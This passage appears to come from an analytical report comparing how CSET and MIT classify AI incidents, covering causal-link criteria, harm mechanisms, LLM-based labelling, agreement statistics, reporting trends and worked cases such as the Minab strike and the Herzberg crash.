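The link field is less strict than the framework. To answer "yes", an annotator had to find that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently, whereas the framework requires that it *would* not have occurred. A "yes" could therefore mean either that the harm depended on how the AI acted or only that it might have.

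Two annotators classified each incident independently. Others then reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. The AIID's description does not cover how reviewers resolved disagreements about the link. According to the description, when sources conflict about discrimination, annotators should mark the answer as unsure and should not infer discrimination from expectation alone.

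CSET did not separate events from issues for intangible harm because, Hoffmann and Frase explain, the boundary is less clear than for tangible harm and AIID reports often lack the detail needed to draw it. A count of intangible harms may therefore include cases in which nobody was harmed. Annotators looked for three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. The victims could be a group that shared a characteristic, whereas tangible harm required a specific, identifiable victim.

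Many AIID incidents did not meet CSET's definition. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 21 of 28 incidents qualified in transport and storage, 14 of 16 in law enforcement, 7 of 15 in health and social work, and 6 of 15 in education. These figures do not show which of the four elements the other incidents lacked, so it is unclear how many lacked the causal link.

CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, according to the taxonomy's public repository.

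### How AI harms arise

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET paper, identified six mechanisms by which AI systems cause harm, based on more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, so Hoffmann then tested the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
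| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | The South Korean company Naver allegedly manipulated its search algorithms to favour its own services |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system that its developer did not intend for that purpose | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' software |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker interferes with how the system behaves | Users wrote prompts that got around ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained instructions for crimes |
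| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated the home care due to more than 19% of people in a programme for the disabled |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising the system fail to catch or overrule its mistakes | Reviewers accepted a voice-recognition system's findings of cheating in English tests, and the UK government cancelled people's visas |
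| Integration harm | The system works as intended but has harmful side effects where an organisation uses it | Chicago police answered so many alerts from gunshot detectors that they reached emergency callers more slowly |

AI failure was the most common mechanism and played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents. An incident could have several mechanisms, so the counts overlap. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built a harmful system or a user had misused an ordinary one, and reported these cases separately. Hoffmann assumed that a harm was unintentional unless there was evidence that it was deliberate, so some incidents in the unintentional categories may have been deliberate.

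The study is most useful on the human and organisational causes that a yes-or-no link between AI and harm leaves out. In the English-test case, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, which should have alerted anyone to a problem. Two staff members had to agree before a result was invalidated, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. Hoffmann thinks they probably trusted the software's output too much and used it as a starting point for their own answer.

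Institutions can also make it hard to overrule a system. NarxCare, a tool used in the United States, gives patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Many states require doctors to consult it before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore follow the score closely, and some patients in pain go without medication they need. The term "overreliance" is accurate here but leaves out the legal pressure on doctors.

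A system's design can also contribute to harm. US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system had handed control back less than one second before impact. The drivers had not been watching the road, but the late handover left them almost no time to correct their mistake.

The Chicago case shows the same difficulty as the chatbot example. An evaluation found that after the detectors arrived, police dispatches roughly doubled and officers took longer to reach emergency callers. A caller who waited too long could seldom prove that the detectors caused the delay. Hoffmann still treats a direct link as essential to AI harm, but the best evidence of this harm comes from comparing many calls.

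### What CSET would require companies to report

In January 2025, CSET published *AI Incidents*, in which Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase propose mandatory incident reporting. Although Frase had co-written the direct-link rule, the paper adopts the OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly". Reports would cover all plausible contributing factors, separating technical ones such as malfunctions from others such as weak governance or misuse. Companies would also have to supply technical documentation and describe existing safeguards. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents to find causes that were not apparent when the report was made.

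This form would collect much better causal evidence than the press provides, and people filing reports could describe a cause without proving that it was necessary. But the proposal treats near misses differently from the 2023 framework. The proposal's example of a near miss is a self-driving car that misses a stop sign at an empty junction, which the framework would classify as a harm issue without imminent harm. The difference matters because the proposal would require companies to report near misses but generally not hazards.

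### The Minab strike under the direct-link rule

The strike on the school in Minab clearly involved a harm event and identifiable victims. Maven, the targeting platform, would also count as an AI system under most definitions, so the only doubt is whether the harm was directly linked to it.

The school would probably have been on the target list even without Maven, so the link depends mainly on whether Maven could have behaved differently. If it had flagged the outdated record, officers might have called off the attack, or they might have ignored the warning, as officials reportedly ignored others. The framework requires that the harm would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently, and the evidence does not establish this. An annotator using the AIID field could defend a "yes", because that field requires only that the harm *may* not have occurred, but "maybe" would be more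 accurate.

The link to AI also depends on which part of Maven was involved. If the platform only copied an old entry from an ordinary database, its AI was no more involved in the strike than the phone's assistant was in the child's call. The link is stronger, though still not certain, if the AI ranked the school among the first day's targets.

Hoffmann lists military targeting systems under harm by design because their developers and users intend them to do harm. That label does not explain why Maven helped to select a school. The excessive trust in Maven that officials described fits "failure of human oversight" better, and Hoffmann allows both labels at once. A reporter using the form that CSET proposed in 2025 could list Maven, the outdated record and the ignored warnings as plausible contributing factors without deciding whether any one of them was necessary for the strike to happen.

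## How MIT classifies the causes and severity of AI incidents

MIT gives each incident one of three labels, "human", "AI" or "other", according to who or what mainly caused the harm. CSET's annotators instead judged whether a harm depended on an AI system, and they could answer "maybe".

MIT researchers first designed these labels to classify risks in their AI Risk Repository. It catalogues risks described in documents, such as the possibility that a chatbot will leak personal data. Their AI Incident Tracker uses the same labels for events reported to the AIID.

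### The AI Risk Repository

By 2024, dozens of documents had listed the risks of AI, and they often used the same word for different problems. "Privacy" could refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government watching its citizens. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered these lists into one database in *The AI Risk Repository*. They found 17,288 articles and screened 7,945, using software to predict which were most likely to be relevant. They then read 91 in full and kept 43. They recorded each risk as its authors had presented it.

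The first version of the repository came out in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the fourth and current version in December 2025. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, reports that this version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so the total shows how finely authors have divided up the subject rather than how dangerous AI is.

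Some of the documents sorted risks by cause and others by type of harm, so Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies. They based the causal taxonomy on Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of ways an AI system could become dangerous, and the domain taxonomy on a 2022 list of language-model risks. In each case, they changed the original categories until the risks fitted.

The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

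1. discrimination and toxicity, such as biased decisions or hate speech
2. privacy and security, such as leaks of personal data
3. misinformation, such as a chatbot's false answers
4. malicious actors and misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks
5. human-computer interaction, such as trusting a system too much
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as worse jobs or heavy energy use
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations, such as unreliable software

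Slattery and colleagues meant the domains to describe effects, but some domain names also imply a cause. "Malicious actors" implies that somebody misused a system, and "failures" implies that the system went wrong. An incident's domain label can therefore conflict with its causal label.

### The causal taxonomy

The causal taxonomy has three parts, and each risk gets exactly one label in each part. The definitions below follow the 2026 paper.

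| Part | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | The risk arises from humans and AI interacting, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
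| | Other | The source does not clearly specify the intent |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment |
| | Other | The risk occurs in both phases, or the source does not clearly specify when |

The entity label "Other" covers both cases where the evidence shows that a person and an AI system caused the harm together and cases where nobody knows what caused it. A well-documented case of overreliance could therefore get the same label as a case with no causal evidence.

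The labels also depend on the source, because the coders recorded causes as the documents presented them and did not judge whether the documents were right. This makes sense for a catalogue of other people's claims, but an incident's label may only repeat a journalist's attribution.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between human and AI as the cause of a risk is a simplification, because many risks come from the two interacting. They have not formally tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably.

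### From risks to incidents

The tracker allows only one cause per incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the language models in its tests had to choose a single category in each taxonomy. It suggests that a future version could score the relevance of every category instead. Scores would let the tracker show both human and AI causes for an incident that it must now label "other".

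The tracker has rarely labeled the entity "other". The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows automatically generated labels for 988 incidents. The entity is AI in 699, human in 281 and "other" in 8 (under 1%). By contrast, 21% of the coded risks in the repository are "other".

Some of this gap is unsurprising. A document may warn about "privacy" without saying who would violate it, while a news story usually names somebody. The AIID page also defines the entity as the "main cause", which encourages choosing between human and AI even when both contributed. But it is hard to believe that fewer than one incident in a hundred had an ambiguous or joint cause, given how often people act on an AI system's output.

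Another problem is that the intent labels do not show whose intention they describe. The same page lists 416 incidents as intentional, but only 289 have "human" or "other" as the entity, so at least 127 must be labeled both "AI" and "intentional". Some of these may involve systems that a developer built to deceive. Others may be frauds in which a person intended the harm, but the language model named the AI as the cause because the AI produced the fake video.

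The distinction between human and AI causes is also unclear for ordinary errors. The AIID page classifies choosing poor training data as a human cause and generating harmful content as an AI cause. If a developer trains a chatbot on abusive text and the chatbot then insults users, both labels fit.

### How the tracker classifies a report

Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker, described how it worked in April 2025. According to Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, it called Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet twice for each incident:

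1. In the first call, the model read the AIID's reports, summarised the incident and identified the harms. It then assigned the domain, subdomain and causal labels.
2. In the second call, the model rated the severity of each kind of harm. It received structured information about the harms but not the reports' commentary, which had contributed to misclassifications.

Having the model list the harms in one call and rate their severity in a second should make the rating less sensitive to a journalist's tone, but mistakes in the first call can still affect it. If the model misses an injury when it lists the harms, it can't rate that injury in the second call.

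The tool also stores a short justification for every decision, such as why the model attributed an incident to the AI and not the user, though a language model's stated reason is not always what produced its answer.

The tool also gives each incident a confidence rating, which reflects whether the reports contained enough information to classify it reliably. The rating does not measure how likely it is that AI caused the harm, so a long investigation report could justify high confidence even if the investigators disagreed about the cause.

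The company Arcola AI now builds and runs the tracker's pipeline, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 incidents in the collection. In June 2026 the tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4, and MIT planned to reclassify every incident with a newer model and revised instructions. A recent version of the tracker's *Incident View* still includes the confidence rating.

### The severity scale

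The domain taxonomy has no categories for deaths, financial losses or damaged property, so Mylius added a severity scale based on CSET's categories of harm. The scale originally covered ten kinds of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, it now also covers psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, for a total of 13. Each kind has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

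"Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a "negligible" rating for psychological harm could mean that the victims were barely upset or that no reporter asked them. The scale also leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Mylius warns against comparing levels across categories, so a "severe" financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a "severe" injury.

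The severity rating describes the harm, regardless of how much the AI contributed to it. A death in which a chatbot played a small part is rated as severe as one that software caused alone. Anyone who measures the harm done by AI by counting severe incidents will therefore include harm that would have happened anyway.

In an older version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident View* listed scores for reported direct and indirect harm in the ten original categories. It did not define the two terms, and the current description of the scale does not mention them. Clear definitions would help readers distinguish direct harm, such as a crash caused by driving software, from indirect harm, such as a wrongful arrest after an officer trusted a face match.

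### The Herzberg crash under MIT's labels

A self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. Her death is one of the best-documented incidents in the AIID, but it is hard to label. The labels below were assigned by hand using MIT's definitions and may differ from the tracker's own.

All three entity labels are defensible. "Human" fits because US investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. "AI" fits because the software was late to recognize Herzberg. "Other" fits best under the 2026 definition, because the operator was supposed to catch the software's mistakes and did not.

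The intent is clearly "unintentional", but the timing is less obvious. According to the AIID page, deployment means use by end users and not just by developers. Uber was still testing the car with its own operator at the wheel, so a strict reader would choose "pre-deployment", though someone who counts driving on public roads as deployment would choose "post-deployment".

The domain could be "AI system safety, failures and limitations", because of the software's weakness, or "human-computer interaction", because the operator relied too much on the software. The tracker also assigns one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels. "High risk" seems most likely, since the software controlled the safety of a vehicle.

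The death belongs well above "negligible" for physical harm on the severity scale. Most other categories would be "negligible", though psychological harm could be higher if the reports described the death's effect on the family. Confidence should be high because investigators published so much about the crash, but it would still be unclear whether to classify the entity as human, AI or "other".

### How well the labels match human judgement

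Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale. Some incidents had much wider gaps, which Mylius partly attributed to thin or inconsistent reports. Disagreement was more common for qualitative harms than for harms that people can count.

MIT ran a more careful pilot in 2026. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents using only the AIID's reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. MIT compared the classifications of eight language models with those labels.

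For severity, the pilot used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and it corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two reviewers scored only 0.31 on severity, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. The score may be low partly because most incidents cause no harm in most categories, which makes chance agreement high and allows a few disputed ratings to pull the score down. Even so, 0.31 is a low standard for judging a model.

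Several models met or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, domains and causes without any change to their instructions. Causes were the easiest task, and every model did comfortably better on it than the reviewers had done with each other. However, the comparison favours the models. Suppose two reviewers each choose the right label 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right in only 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8), and choosing the same wrong label could raise their agreement to at most 68%. A model that is also right 80% of the time will match a perfect final label in 80% of cases, so it will seem better than the reviewers even though it is equally accurate.

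A third reviewer who had no part in the final labels would provide a fairer comparison. Because the reviewers could not use outside evidence, even perfect agreement would show only that the models interpreted the reports as the reviewers did, not that the reports gave the correct cause.

The models did worst on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the final labels less than expected by chance. MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every taxonomy. But MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for new ones. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

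MIT reports on its *Harm Taxonomy* page that the tracker agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. On the tracker's main page, MIT states that it has not yet completed a systematic validation study. These statements can both be true, since ten incidents are enough for a pilot but not for a systematic study. The main page is the better guide to how far the labels can be relied on.

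*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers some further evidence on how well language models judge incidents. The researchers are mainly from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, but Mylius and Slattery are co-authors, so the study is not independent of MIT. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku decide whether incidents matched two narrow questions, one about injuries or damage involving self-driving cars and one about chatbots and self-harm. They did not test the tracker.

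Three people rated the car incidents and four rated the chatbot incidents. The model agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other on whether an incident matched the whole question. Average kappa was 0.69 between the model and people and 0.56 between people for the car incidents, and 0.81 and 0.68 for the chatbot incidents. But the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other on whether the relevant harm had occurred in the car incidents (0.51 against 0.80). Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check because the sample was too small for a proper statistical comparison. The exercise also did not test whether the model could tell if AI had caused a harm.

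### What the trends show

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents in its tracker classified as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also grew, while the share due to unreliable or incapable systems fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

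The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, from an earlier version of the tracker, classifies 35% of all incidents under malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation.

Some of this shift is probably real, because cheap image and voice generators gave fraudsters new tools. Classification errors are a less likely explanation for the rise in intentional incidents, because the same pipeline classified every year and scams are usually easy to recognize as deliberate. The growing share attributed to humans is less reliable, because the model may label either the scammer or the software as the main cause.

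Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors simply submitted articles they had come across. A few people interested in deepfakes could therefore change the mix of incidents in the database. Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

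Even if every incident were reported, the total would not show whether AI had become more dangerous, because incidents also rise as people use AI more. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in the United States, where reported incidents involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

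The same method works poorly for fraud, which accounts for much of the tracker's trend, because criminals do not announce their attempts and failed scams seldom appear in records. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams. The tracker can show that reported frauds make up a growing share of the AIID, but not that a given attempt has become more likely to succeed.

As with the themes in the OECD's monitor, a falling share of system failures is no proof that systems have become more reliable.

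Pre-deployment incidents make up no more than a few per cent of the total in any year. This is mostly because journalists and the public rarely hear about harm inside a developer's offices. Another reason is that the timing label records when the harm occurs. If a developer's bad training data leads a hospital's software to misdiagnose patients two years later, the incident will probably count as post-deployment.

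### The Minab strike under MIT's labels

For the missile attack on the school in Minab, the entity label is again the hardest to choose. "Human" fits the outdated record, the ignored warnings and the decision to strike. "AI" would be hard to defend, because Maven, the targeting platform, recommended a site that people had already listed. If officers trusted Maven too much, as officials told Bloomberg, "other" is the best label under the 2026 definition. But "other" would also apply if nobody knew what Maven had contributed, so readers could not tell from the label which of the two a coder believed.

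The intent would be "unintentional" if the military believed it was attacking a Revolutionary Guard site, as the public accounts suggest. The timing is "post-deployment", since the military was already using Maven, though the mistake in the target list was years old.

The strike could plausibly fall under any of three domains. "Malicious actors and misuse" includes the use of weapons to cause mass harm, although nobody has shown that the military meant to hit a school. "Human-computer interaction" fits the reported overreliance. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" fits if Maven should have caught the outdated record. Only one domain can be recorded, so the tracker's charts would show the strike as misuse, overreliance or a system failure, depending on which was chosen.

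None of the EU AI Act's four risk levels fits, because they do not include an option for military systems outside the Act's scope.

The deaths would rate at or near the top of the severity scale for physical harm, whatever role Maven played in them. A user who filtered the tracker for the most severe incidents would see that rating next to an entity label that might be based on a single reporter's view of who was to blame.
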